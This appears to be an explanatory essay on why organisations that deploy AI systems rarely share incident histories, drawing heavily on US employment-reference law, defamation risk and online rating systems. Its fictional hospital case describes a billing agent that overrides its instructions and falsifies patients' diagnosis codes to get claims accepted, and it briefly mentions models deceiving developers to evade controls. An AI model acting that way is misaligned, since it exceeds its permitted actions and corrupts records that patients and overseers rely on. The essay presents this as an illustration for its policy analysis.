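# Sharing incident histories of AI systems among the organisations that deploy them

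## What is an AI incident history, and who needs it?

An AI incident history records what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with one identifiable AI system across all the organisations that use it. Few such histories exist. An organisation that has trouble with an AI system can repair it or drop it without telling anyone, which leaves the next organisation to adopt it unaware of the trouble. Employers have long faced the same problem with job references, and much of the evidence about what makes organisations share this kind of information comes from employment.

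The following case is fictional. Hospital A licenses a billing agent, software that reads patient records and drafts insurance claims. The hospital's instructions forbid the agent to change the records, but the agent's login allows edits. When an insurer rejects a batch of claims because the diagnoses do not support the treatments, the agent rewrites the diagnosis codes in the patients' records until the insurer accepts the claims. A clerk notices some weeks later. Hospital A switches the agent off, restores the records, cancels the contract without giving a reason and tells nobody outside the hospital what happened. A month later, hospital B buys the same agent and gives it a login that also allows edits.

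### Systems, incidents and near misses

The company that built the billing agent is its developer (EU law says "provider"). The two hospitals are deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own work or services. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools. Its core is a model, the trained component that takes in text and produces text, which may come from a different company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the rest of an agent as two layers of more ordinary software, the harness and the scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, and the harness turns the plan into an action and feeds the outcome back to the model. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and connections to other services.

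These distinctions determine what "the same agent" means. Hospital B may have bought the same product after an update that replaced the model, or may connect it to a records system that works differently. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain. By their account, a full description can include the agent's permissions, memory, accessible data, links to other agents, and every tool with its version. If a history were filed only under the model's name, hospital B would learn very little from it about whether its own installation can edit a diagnosis.

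An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits that people had set for it. Hospital A's trouble with the codes was one. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but something stopped it or it happened to do no harm. Suppose that a week before the trouble with the codes, Hospital A's agent tried to edit a patient's allergy list and the records system blocked the edit. The hospital would probably have thought nothing of it, yet events like this make up most of the available evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of nine safety-critical industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

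Official definitions leave much of this out. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the main ones in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many countries borrow, and the EU's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has already occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes "near harm" events. California's law SB 53 covers four kinds of critical event at developers of the most advanced models. The only kind that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The altered billing codes would easily fit the archive's definition, though its editors might never hear of them. They might be a "serious incident" in the EU, depending on whether they breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, and they fall well outside California's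 list.

Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a failure that recurs in separate deployments is one incident or many. For an incident history, it seems sensible to count each occurrence separately and list them all under one system, since buyers most want to know about recurrence. Otherwise, if the agent goes on to rewrite codes at hospital B, each hospital will believe it has met a freak event.

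### Four flows of information

News of hospital A's trouble could spread through four channels, which discussions of "incident reporting" tend to conflate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, treats this confusion as a practical danger, because a channel built for one purpose works badly for another.

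Reporting from deployer to developer has the most obvious motive, because the deployer wants the product to work. Developers need these reports too. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Consumers similarly complain to whoever is nearest in the supply chain. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of those with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Under *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Pustozerova and colleagues note that lawmakers have deferred the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.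 But a developer that learns of hospital A's trouble still has to decide whether to mention it to hospital B, to which it is trying to sell the agent.

The Frontier Model Forum reserves the term "incident reporting" for reporting from companies to regulators, in which a defined event triggers a one-way notification to an authority that oversees the sector. The thresholds for reporting are set to capture serious events. The EU, for example, requires a report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. These reports help a regulator decide whether to step in, but while they sit in its files they don't help Hospital B decide whether to buy a system.

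The third flow runs from companies to the public, although journalists, researchers and injured people often start it. It is growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of public source and compiled 487 records of events involving agents, disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Most are attacks, security flaws or research demonstrations. Only 92 are failures without an attacker, like hospital A's, and 87 of those had real consequences for somebody. In the hospital study, by contrast, four reports in five involved no harm. The comparison is rough because the two collections define their events differently, but it suggests that near misses hardly ever reach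 the public. Kumar and colleagues state that their data cannot show how many events nobody disclosed.

The last of the four kinds of sharing is between deployers, as when hospital A tells hospital B about an incident, either directly or through a custodian, a body that receives, stores and releases incident reports. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so the argument that it is the rarest of the four is based on deployers' lack of channels and motives for it.

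Reid and colleagues find that existing collections include harms only once they are public, and that nothing gathers the subtler failures that organisations discover internally. The closest working arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum's, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. So far it has involved six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and no hospitals. The Forum reports that it has led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. There is demand for wider sharing, at least in security. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas for work, and information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

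Hospital A has no motive to tell hospital B about an incident. It may get a repair if it tells the developer, and it stays within the law if it tells a regulator where a duty exists. It gets nothing from telling hospital B, but has to spend staff time and face embarrassment, a quarrel with the developer and perhaps a lawsuit. All of the benefit goes to hospital B, which may well be a competitor and does not know there is anything to ask about.

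### What hospital B could do with the history

Hospital B could decline to buy the agent, but that may be the history's least valuable use, because the trouble at hospital A came partly from a login that allowed edits. With read-only access to patient records, the same agent could still draft claims but could not change a diagnosis. Hospital B could also keep the wider access and add checks. For example, a person could approve every change to a clinical field, or a nightly comparison could flag any code that changed after an insurer rejected a claim.

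Without the history, hospital B has to guess which restrictions matter. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations usually get an agent past their own risk assessors by tightly restricting what it can do, which also limits its usefulness. If hospital B knew which permission led to trouble, it could remove that one and keep the others. This requires a fairly detailed history. A record that hospital A stopped using the product is not enough, because the reason could have been a price increase. Hospital B needs to know the agent's instructions and access, what it did, which version was running and whether the developer has changed anything since.

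### The employment parallel

The same problem is familiar in employment. Suppose a billing clerk, rather than an AI agent, falsifies records at hospital A, which finds out and dismisses him. When hospital B telephones for a reference, hospital A confirms only his job title and dates of employment, because a frank answer could bring a lawsuit and saying little does the hospital no harm. Hospital B hires him. Legislators and courts have tried several remedies for this silence, so employment is a useful source of evidence on what works. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable for what it did. Reid and colleagues point this out after raising the idea of assessing an agent more like an apprentice or employee, by building up evidence of its fitness over time.

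### What hospital A's lawyers worry about

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Companies as well as people can sue for defamation, so the developer could sue hospital A over what it told hospital B. A true statement is not defamatory, but defending it in court costs money even when the defence succeeds. The law therefore protects some statements from defamation claims, unless the speaker acts with malice or reckless disregard for the truth. This protection is called qualified privilege.

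The other worry concerns hospital A's own patients and insurers. During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, a court can make the hospital hand over internal documents, and a careful account of how the agent came to rewrite diagnoses would help an opposing lawyer. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, makes this central to his explanation of why companies do not contribute to shared incident data. He founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would keep linked collections of their own, and he writes that after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped.

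An evidentiary privilege keeps a document or communication out of discovery or court. The best known covers confidential exchanges between lawyers and their clients. Evidentiary privilege is unrelated to qualified privilege, and it can discourage sharing, because a company that gives a protected document to an outsider may lose the protection. Hospital A's lawyers would have that reason to object to sending hospital B the investigation report, even if they were sure it was all true.

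A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from some legal consequence if they report under stated conditions. In US aviation, for example, pilots and others report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator cannot use those reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. How much a safe harbor helps depends on which consequence it removes. Someone protected from a regulator's penalty could still be sued for defamation by the developer, and a rule that also barred defamation claims would not keep the report from a patient's lawyer.

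### Chilling disclosure

A rule meant to reveal failures can lead people to stop recording or reporting them. Some of the most direct evidence for this effect, called chilling disclosure, comes from cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with the aftermath of such attacks in the United States. Two court decisions, the first in 2020, had made lawyers doubt that they could keep investigators' reports out of discovery, which exists so that courts can see what happened. The lawyers responded by having fewer reports written. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell the investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for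 a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, since "we would have to document all the screw ups."

As Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. The position of a hacking victim also differs somewhat from that of a hospital whose own software went wrong, but the incentive looks the same. Reporting duties in one channel can also discourage sharing in another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary sharing scheme exposes them to such duties.

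Duties to disclose do not always backfire. Wei and Heim cite a study of US data breaches, Kesari (2023), which found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. McGregor also notes that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which partly serve as incident records without using the word "harm". At hospital A, the clerk's discovery might be recorded as a support ticket about a misconfigured login. If the lawyers ask her to describe it by telephone instead, there will be no document for a patient's lawyer to demand or for hospital A to send to hospital B.

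## Why do employers stay silent about former employees who did harm?

Hospital A probably stayed silent about its dishonest billing clerk partly because employers fear defamation suits, which is the usual explanation. Former employees seem to sue over references fairly seldom, but the fear still keeps employers silent, mainly because they gain almost nothing by giving a frank reference.

### What employers say they do

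Most of the survey evidence comes from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an American association of personnel managers. *Opening the Channels of Communication Among Employers* (Oliver, 1999) reports that 63% of personnel managers in SHRM's 1995 survey refused to give information about former employees for fear of being sued. Published figures for 1998 differ. Carolyn Hirschman's article for SHRM, which draws on a survey of 854 human resources (HR) professionals, puts the share of organisations that refuse to give references at about one in five. *ADR Encourages Accurate and Timely Employment References in an Increasingly Violent Workplace* (Loveland, Jasperson and colleagues, 2004) gives 45% for an SHRM survey of the same year. In 2004 SHRM surveyed 345 of its members, and 54% of their organisations did not provide references, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR.

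These figures are not good evidence of a trend. The share of silent employers is unlikely to have fallen by two thirds in three years and then nearly tripled, so differences in question wording probably explain much of the change. An employer that confirms only dates of employment could truthfully answer that it gives references or that it doesn't. None of the figures directly measures the share of employers that give only a name, a job title and dates, though lawyers and personnel managers describe this as the norm. The practice seems to have lasted, though the evidence for this is one practitioner's impression. In *Don't Skip Reference Checking, Even if It Seems Pro Forma* (Smith, 2023), an attorney who runs a screening company advises employers to call former employers even though they usually disclose only the start date, end date and job title.

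In the 2004 survey, unlike the others, SHRM also asked its members what they learned when they telephoned other employers. *Getting to Know the Candidate* (Burke and Schramm, 2005) reports that 68% always got adequate information about dates of employment. On job performance, 19% always did and another 51% sometimes did. On violent or bizarre behaviour, only 6% always did and 25% sometimes did, while 22% never did. So although over half of organisations claimed to give no references, 70% of those who asked about performance got adequate information at least some of the time.

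Part of the gap arises because somebody who calls many employers can answer "sometimes" even if only a few of them talk. The rest probably arises because people don't always follow the policy. HR departments write the policy and answer the surveys, but a caller who reaches the person's old supervisor may hear much more. The professional reference-checkers whom Hirschman interviewed for SHRM said that the vast majority of people will talk if the caller approaches them well. One heard in confidence that an applicant for a top finance job had settled a former employer's accusation of embezzlement. Reference-checkers sell this skill, so they have some reason to exaggerate it, but their account fits the survey.

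Employers can also hint at a problem. Burke and Schramm found that 83% of those who asked whether a former employee was eligible for rehire always or sometimes got an adequate answer, a higher rate than for any other question except dates of employment. A "no" alerts the caller without stating any fact that the former employee could dispute. But the caller can't be sure what it means, because some companies never rehire anybody.

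The figures on violence are hard to interpret, because most applicants have never been violent at work and it isn't obvious what an adequate answer about them would be. Still, 65% of those who asked about malpractice or professional discipline rarely or never got an adequate answer, compared with 31% for job performance. Such self-reports can establish that employers commonly have restrictive policies, and that callers find it harder to learn about serious misconduct than about ordinary performance. They are poor evidence of motive, because fear of being sued is a respectable reason to give a surveyor, and a manager who simply has no interest in helping a competitor might well give the same one.

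### How often former employees sue

Employers' fear of defamation suits took hold in the 1980s, when some former employees won large sums. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that one employee won nearly $2 million after a former supervisor used the word "sociopath", and that employers were the defendants in about a third of all slander and libel verdicts. *Defamation in the Workplace* (1989) gives the same fraction for defamation cases in general. This fraction alarmed personnel departments, but it only compares employers with newspapers and other defendants, and doesn't measure how likely a reference is to lead to a suit. It also includes cases about remarks that never left the company.

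In *Employer (Ir)rationality and the Demise of Employment References* (1992), Ramona Paetzold and Steven Willborn examined the case law to see whether employers' fear of defamation suits was rational. According to Long's summary in *The Forgotten Role of Consent in Defamation and Employment Reference Cases* (2015), they concluded that former employees had won relatively few claims over negative references, and that the number had probably not grown. If so, employers stopped giving references in response to a rise in successful suits that never happened. Long also cites later evidence that such suits are rare, including a tally of only eight reported defamation cases over references in Ohio as of 2001 and an estimate that the incidence of litigation is "two percent or less".

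Loveland and colleagues quote much gloomier figures, at third hand, from a 2000 management textbook, which reports over 10,000 suits since 1983, with the former employee winning 70% of them and an average award above $500,000. Over some seventeen years, that is roughly 600 suits a year in a country where millions of people change jobs annually, so the number of suits is compatible with a low risk. The 70% win rate is harder to reconcile with Loveland and colleagues' statement that employers usually defend themselves successfully.

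The two claims may describe different groups of cases. Verkerke (1998), in *Legal Regulation of Employment Reference Practices*, objects to Paetzold and Willborn's finding that employers often win on summary judgment, when a judge decides a case without a trial. Employers can settle the claims they might lose and fight only those they expect to win, so they will win most of the cases that lawyers can read about, whatever the law is like. Counts of jury verdicts have the opposite bias. They make former employees look more successful than they are, because a case that reaches a jury has survived the employer's attempts to have it thrown out and is likely to be stronger than average.

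Better court records alone would not show how risky a frank reference is. Hospital A needs to know the chance of being sued *if it tells hospital B about the falsified records*. All the counts of lawsuits come from a period when many employers said very little, and nobody sues over a confirmation of dates. A low count could mean that frank references are safe, or that hardly anyone gives them. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many frank, negative references employers give, and none of these works has that number. Without it, even "two percent or less" is ambiguous. If 2% of frank negative references led to a suit, a lawyer could reasonably advise against giving them.

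The legal protection is also weaker than it looks. Nearly all American courts extend qualified privilege to references, but a jury usually decides whether an employer has abused it. Verkerke cites a case in which an employer had recorded that it dismissed a man for lack of cooperation. The man testified that the real reason was professional jealousy, and the judge held that his testimony was enough to send the case to trial. Loveland and colleagues estimate that a successful defence costs $20,000 in the simplest cases and $80,000 or more in those that go to trial.

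Former employees can also sue over a bad reference on grounds other than defamation. Oliver describes *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court held that a former employee could sue over a bad reference allegedly given in retaliation for a discrimination complaint. But Verkerke notes that former employees seldom sue for defamation alone and mostly add it to a claim that the employer dismissed them unlawfully. If a dismissed employee was going to sue anyway, the defamation claim that a frank reference adds to the lawsuit perhaps doesn't increase the employer's costs much.

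### Why a small risk is enough

Suppose that an employer weighs a frank reference as it would any other gamble. Let *p* be the chance that the former employee sues, *D* the cost of defending the suit, *q* the chance of losing it and *L* the award if the employer loses. Speaking costs the employer *p*(*D* + *qL*) on average, since it pays for a defence in every suit but pays the award only when it loses. Let *B* be whatever the employer gains by speaking, and *S* the liability it can expect if it stays silent and the person does harm elsewhere. The employer speaks only if

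*B* + *S* > *p*(*D* + *qL*).

In an invented example, the chance of a suit is 1 in 200 (*p* = 0.005), a defence costs $50,000, the employer loses a quarter of the time and the award is $200,000. The right-hand side is then 0.005 × ($50,000 + 0.25 × $200,000) = $500. That is a trivial sum for a hospital, but it is enough to keep hospital A quiet if it gains nothing by speaking and risks nothing by staying silent, because the left-hand side is then zero.

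The result hardly depends on the numbers. If suits are ten times rarer, the expected cost falls to $50. If the textbook figures are right and former employees win 70% of suits and $500,000 on average, it rises to $2,000. An employer with nothing to gain makes the same decision in every case. Half of the original $500 is defence cost, so it would still face an expected cost of $250 if it were certain to win every suit. (Many states have passed reference immunity statutes, which mostly work on the chance of losing.)

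The debate over whether employers' fear of lawsuits is rational may matter less than it seems. In *Addressing the Cloud over Employee References* (1997), Long suggests that employers' misconception about the likelihood of being sued is perhaps the greatest single reason they withhold references. In *Solving the Employee Reference Problem* (2009), Dau-Schmidt and Finkin argue instead that employers are not unduly afraid, but have no assurance that others will give them references in return for the risk and cost of providing one. Finkin told the University of Illinois news bureau that "there's nothing in it for employers".

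The two explanations lead to different remedies. If employers stay silent because they overestimate the risk, publishing the true odds should help, and Long does propose that employers' associations assess and document the real risk. If they stay silent because they gain nothing by speaking, accurate odds would change little, because an employer that learned the expected cost was $50 instead of $2,000 would still have no reason to pay it. As a matter of logic, I think the inequality supports Dau-Schmidt and Finkin, though exaggerated fear could easily make matters worse.

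Verkerke gives good evidence that employers' silence depends partly on how little they gain from sharing information. Employers freely record and share damaging information about employees inside the company, although defamation law in most US jurisdictions treats internal and external statements alike. If liability alone kept employers quiet, they should be nearly as careful in their own files. Verkerke argues that managers need the information to run the business, and need a written record in case a dismissed employee sues, but gain nothing by sharing it outside the company. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of these benefits, because former employees sue much more readily than current ones, which makes external statements riskier.

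Long finds that most employers have kept their restrictive reference policies, even though consent forms could make their legal risk much smaller. Many lawyers now advise employers to have applicants sign a form that permits former employers to talk and releases them from liability. Long shows that courts often read this consent very broadly. In one of Long's hypothetical cases, a company tells a man that it is firing him for bringing in too little revenue, then falsely tells his next employer that he padded his expenses. If he had signed a release and then sued, the company would have a good chance of winning. Some risk remains, because a release does not prevent a former employee from suing, and Loveland and colleagues note that courts resist releases where federal discrimination law applies.

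Employers might benefit from giving candid references in two ways, which would mean that *B* is not close to zero. Paetzold and Willborn suggested that good workers should prefer an employer known for candid references, which will help them find their next job, while poor workers should avoid it. Verkerke doubts that applicants know or care much about a company's reference policy before they join, which seems right. Reciprocity is more promising. Two hospitals in the same town that regularly hire each other's staff might each speak frankly in the expectation that the other will do so next time. In a large labour market, however, a hospital that gives a warning may never hear from the recipient again, and the recipient can accept the warning without ever returning the favour. One reference-checker quoted in Hirschman's article calls it hypocritical that the companies most determined to say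 nothing are the most anxious to learn about applicants. The inequality predicts this behaviour, because employers benefit from receiving references but not from giving them.

The remaining term, *S*, is also small. Ashby (2004), in *Employment References*, observes that a policy of minimal references practically eliminates an employer's risk, both of defamation and of liability for misleading the next employer. In a Michigan case that Oliver and Verkerke both discuss, a man with twenty-four disciplinary warnings, for conduct including violence and drug use, went on to murder somebody at his next workplace. The court held that his former employer had no duty to disclose the warnings. (Courts have been less forgiving of employers who actively mislead, under the theory of negligent referral.)

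In that case, though, the new employer had never contacted the old one. Employers also hire dangerous people because they don't ask past employers about them. Burke and Schramm found that 96% of organisations did some kind of background check, but only 66% of those required a reference from at least one past employer or supervisor.

### What frank references would cost

Still, more talk is not always better, because a warning may be false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a true warning about the clerk has a one in ten chance of sparing hospital B a loss of $100,000. The warning is worth $10,000 to hospital B and costs hospital A $500, so the two hospitals together lose $9,500 on average if hospital A stays silent. This calculation doesn't apply to a false warning.

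Verkerke's economic analysis is largely about this problem. Employers know little about people when they hire them and learn more by watching them work. Dismissing those who do badly can free them to find jobs that suit them better, but this works poorly when the next employer cannot see what the last one learned. Employers put people in the wrong jobs, which Verkerke calls mismatching, and some workers move from job to job without finding a better fit, which is called churning. Frank references would reduce both, but more references could worsen a third problem, scarring, in which employers treat a bad signal as a reason to reject people who could have done the job well.

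Verkerke concludes that there is a trade-off between the quantity and quality of information. The threat of a defamation suit deters some true warnings, but it also gives employers a reason to check damaging claims before repeating them. Weakening liability is therefore worthwhile only if the extra information makes up for the extra errors. Verkerke thinks defamation law strikes about the right balance for most jobs, and would limit special disclosure systems to high-risk occupations, where a bad hire can do terrible harm. This is a judgement, as Verkerke doesn't estimate how many references are false or how many more would be under weaker rules.

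Scarring may also help to explain why employers stay silent about all their former employees. If hospital A praised its good clerks and declined to comment on its bad ones, callers would soon learn what "no comment" meant. That reply could then be nearly as damaging as an accusation, and much vaguer. If the hospital confirms only dates of employment for everyone, callers can't tell the dishonest clerks from the honest ones, but the honest ones lose the recommendation they had earned.

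### Quiet departures

Employers often also have a positive reason to keep quiet. Verkerke describes a partly hypothetical case, based on two real ones, in which a student accuses a science teacher of sexual misconduct. The principal believes her and threatens to dismiss him. The teacher agrees to resign at the end of the school year, and in exchange the principal agrees not to mention the allegation to anyone who asks about him. The teacher leaves with a letter based on his excellent appraisals and finds another job teaching the same age group, where a student reports that he assaulted her.

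Under an agreement like this, the school promises silence in exchange for the teacher leaving without a contested dismissal. If the principal later speaks, the teacher can sue the school for breach of contract. Truth is not by itself a defence to that claim, as it would be to a defamation claim. Confidential settlements of lawsuits work in much the same way. Such agreements tend to cover the worst conduct, because an employer has little need to bargain with someone who was only slow at the job.

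Some employers go further and mislead other employers. Loveland and colleagues recount the case of Paul Calden, who made death threats against coworkers and brought a pistol to the office during his nine months at the insurer Allstate. Allstate fired him. Its policy prohibited all references, but it gave another insurer, Fireman's Fund, a letter stating that he had resigned voluntarily in a corporate restructuring. Fireman's Fund hired him and soon fired him, and he came back and shot five of his former supervisors at lunch. Survivors and relatives sued Allstate, which settled for an undisclosed sum. One legal scholar cited by Loveland and colleagues believes Allstate would have been immune if it had followed its policy and said nothing.

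Charles Cullen's career is the best-known example from hospitals. Cullen worked as a nurse at a series of hospitals in New Jersey and Pennsylvania until his arrest in 2003, and later pleaded guilty to murdering more than two dozen patients, typically with overdoses of hospital drugs. Several of his employers became suspicious and dismissed him or let him leave, and the next hospital generally learned little about why. Each decision may have looked prudent to the hospital making it, but together they allowed him to keep working for years. His case is extreme and can't be used to estimate how often hospitals pass a dangerous employee on to another employer.

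The Cullen case also shows a motive that the inequality omits. A hospital that warned others about a nurse would have been telling them, and potentially its own patients' families, that something might have gone badly wrong on its wards. Embarrassment is part of the motive, and so is legal liability. Verkerke lists jury awards against employers who negligently hired or kept dangerous people, including $4.2 million in a California case of sexual molestation by a teacher. A frank reference may be evidence that the employer knew about the danger and, if it was slow to act, that it knew for some time. This risk is separate from defamation and is highest where the harm was greatest.

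Employers may also stay silent because they suspect wrongdoing but cannot prove it. Ashby imagines a productive manager, Adam, who once got into a fight with a subordinate. Each man said that the other had thrown the first punch, the company could not establish who was right, and Adam then worked there for two more years without trouble. Ashby argues that a duty to warn Adam's next employer would make the company act as judge and jury, and that being labelled violent could make it extremely hard for him to find work. A manager who says nothing about the fight may be protecting the company, or may think that mentioning it would be unfair to Adam.

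Employers may act out of loyalty or kindness, but Burke and Schramm mention that some give falsely favourable references to get rid of a bad worker. Ashby, by contrast, cites an HR executive who would feel obliged to tell a future employer about something as serious as bank fraud. Such people may account for some of the frank answers in the 2004 survey, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to base its policy on their sense of duty.

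### Candour in online ratings

With job references, it is hard to separate the fear of lawsuits from these other motives for silence. Online marketplaces make this somewhat easier, because people there rate one another constantly and hardly ever sue over it.

Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied retaliation in *Engineering Trust*, using data from eBay and a laboratory market.

When buyers and sellers could see each other's ratings before leaving their own, a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return, so many kept quiet or stayed polite. In the laboratory, researchers separately tested hiding each side's rating until both had submitted one, and letting buyers leave additional ratings that sellers could not answer with their own. Both changes made feedback more informative.

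Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz tested a similar idea on Airbnb, the home-rental site, in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*. The site randomly assigned some listings to a system that revealed the guest's and host's reviews at the same time. Retaliation fell and people left more reviews, but ratings became only slightly more negative. Fear of retaliation evidently explained some of the reviewers' politeness but left much of it unexplained.

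*Reputation Inflation*, by Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden, offers a closer parallel to job references. It studies online marketplaces, including one where employers hire freelancers. Public ratings there climbed over the years until most were near the maximum. When the marketplace also asked employers for private feedback that the freelancer would not see, some who had praised a worker in public were much more critical. They may have feared retaliation. They may also have been reluctant to damage somebody's livelihood, a concern that hiding the rating from the worker does not remove if future employers can still use it.

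In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr compared workers' online reviews of their employers before and after some US states stopped companies from using non-disclosure agreements to conceal unlawful conduct such as harassment. Workers became more willing to post negative information once the laws took effect, which suggests that such agreements suppress warnings people would otherwise give. However, this was a comparison across states rather than a randomised experiment, and unlike references, the reviews were written by workers about employers.

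These results apply only partly to organisations. A guest who reviews a flat decides alone what to write, but at hospital A the supervisor who knows what the clerk did does not set the reference policy, and the lawyers who set it have no contact with the people at hospital B who would benefit from a warning. Simultaneous reveal also requires both sides to have something to submit, but a dismissed clerk has no rating of hospital A to withhold. Concealing the source is harder too. A marketplace can blend one employer's criticism into an average of fifty ratings, but a clerk with only one previous employer will know who criticised him.

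## Did laws protecting honest references make employers speak?

About forty American states have passed laws to protect employers who give honest references. No study appears to have measured whether these laws changed what employers tell one another, and most lawyers who have examined the laws think they changed very little. Meanwhile, courts have made misleading praise riskier for employers, so saying nothing looks even safer.

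### The protection employers already had

Even before these laws, employers could rely on qualified privilege. Courts apply it to references because the old and new employers share an interest in knowing how the person worked. Without it, an employer can be liable for a false and damaging reference just by being careless about the truth. Once the employer establishes the privilege, the former employee has to prove that the employer abused it.

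According to Long's 1997 survey of these laws, an employer can lose the privilege by making a statement it knew was false, recklessly disregarding whether it was false, speaking for an improper purpose, telling people who had no need to know, or disclosing more than the purpose reasonably required. Suppose hospital A tells hospital B that a billing clerk falsified records, and it later turns out that a colleague had been using the clerk's login. The privilege would protect hospital A if it honestly and reasonably believed what it said. It would probably not protect an announcement to the whole town. Verkerke cites a case in which a company printed the reason for a man's dismissal in its newsletter, and two of his wife's colleagues at the local hospital read it.

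Verkerke calls the privilege a "somewhat porous shield", and reference immunity statutes were meant to make it more solid.

### One statute, clause by clause

North Carolina passed a typical statute in 1997. *Giving Lawful and Helpful Job References* (Joanna Carey Smith, 1999) reprints it with a commentary for public employers. The statute protects an employer that gives information about a current or former employee to a prospective employer, if either the prospective employer or the employee asked for it. A hospital would be protected if it answered another hospital's enquiry, but not if it called other hospitals on its own initiative to warn them. The statute also protects people who speak on the employer's behalf, but only if they have authority to give references. This excludes supervisors who ignore company policy, who seem to be the source of much of the frank talk between employers.

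The employer may discuss the person's "job history", which the statute does not define, and "job performance". Job performance includes skills, abilities and traits that bear on future work, whether the person is suitable for re-employment, and why a former employee left. Hospital A could therefore disclose the falsified records, and it would be immune from civil liability for the disclosure and its consequences.

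A former employee can defeat the immunity by showing that, more likely than not, the information was false and the employer knew, or "reasonably should have known", that it was false. Under that wording, a merely careless employer can lose its protection, whereas the common-law rule that Long describes generally requires recklessness. But North Carolina's courts had already applied roughly the same standard. The statute's last clause leaves the common-law privilege intact, and Smith concludes that the legislature clarified the existing protection without adding a new defence.

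Some other states protect employers more. *Is A Job Reference Really a Reference?* (Elder and Gerdes, 2007) lists twelve that require the former employee to show bad faith by "clear and convincing evidence", a harder standard to meet. The details vary widely among the laws collected in *Exploring Policies to Prevent "Passing the Harasser" in Higher Education* (Serio, Blamey and colleagues, 2023). Kansas gives employers absolute immunity, even if they act with malice, for disclosing dates of employment, pay and job duties. The immunity also covers written evaluations and the reason for leaving if the employer answers a written request in writing. Arizona presumes that a large employer acted in good faith only if it regularly gives such information, so a company that does so only for people it dislikes doesn't get the presumption.

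The reference laws in Delaware, Georgia and South Dakota do not protect an employer that breaks a nondisclosure agreement. In those states, a school that had promised to keep quiet in exchange for a teacher's resignation could not rely on the law if it later warned another school.

### Forty laws and little sign of change

Before 1995, only five states had a law protecting honest references. Long counted at least 26 in 1997, and Elder and Gerdes counted 40 in September 2006. Serio and colleagues list 39 as of 2022, though they warn that their table may be incomplete. It adds Nebraska and a Massachusetts law that covers only care providers such as hospices, but omits three states that Elder and Gerdes counted.

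Long predicted that most of the laws would fail to persuade cautious employers to speak. A few years later, Cooper (2001), in *Job Reference Immunity Statutes*, judged the laws "of little use" and said minimal references were still standard practice. Elder and Gerdes found no conclusive evidence that the laws had made firms significantly more willing to talk.

These are informed judgements, not measurements of a causal effect. A proper study looks feasible, because states adopted their laws in different years. A researcher could compare how employers' policies changed in states that passed a law with how they changed in states that had none, much as Sockin, Sojourner and Starr did for laws restricting non-disclosure agreements. For now, almost the only evidence is the personnel managers' surveys, which are hard to compare with one another. The share refusing to give references was nine percentage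 points lower in 2004 than in 1995, while the number of states with a law rose to 38. These figures are also national, so they don't separate states with a law from states without one. They are consistent with a modest effect or with none.

There is slightly better evidence that the laws help employers who are sued. Elder and Gerdes describe *Noel v. River Hills Wilsons* (2003), in which a California employer carelessly gave incorrect information about a former employee. The court held that the state's statute protected the employer from liability because it had been neither dishonest nor reckless. Elder and Gerdes also report Cooper's impression that employers were disposing of such cases earlier, without a trial.

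### Why protection was not enough

The laws mostly reduce the employer's chance of losing a suit, which is only part of what a suit costs. In the earlier invented example, a frank reference had an expected cost of $500. Suppose that a statute cuts the chance of losing to one in twenty, so that *q* falls from 0.25 to 0.05, but leaves the chance of a suit, the defence cost and the award unchanged. The expected cost becomes

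0.005 × ($50,000 + 0.05 × $200,000) = $300.

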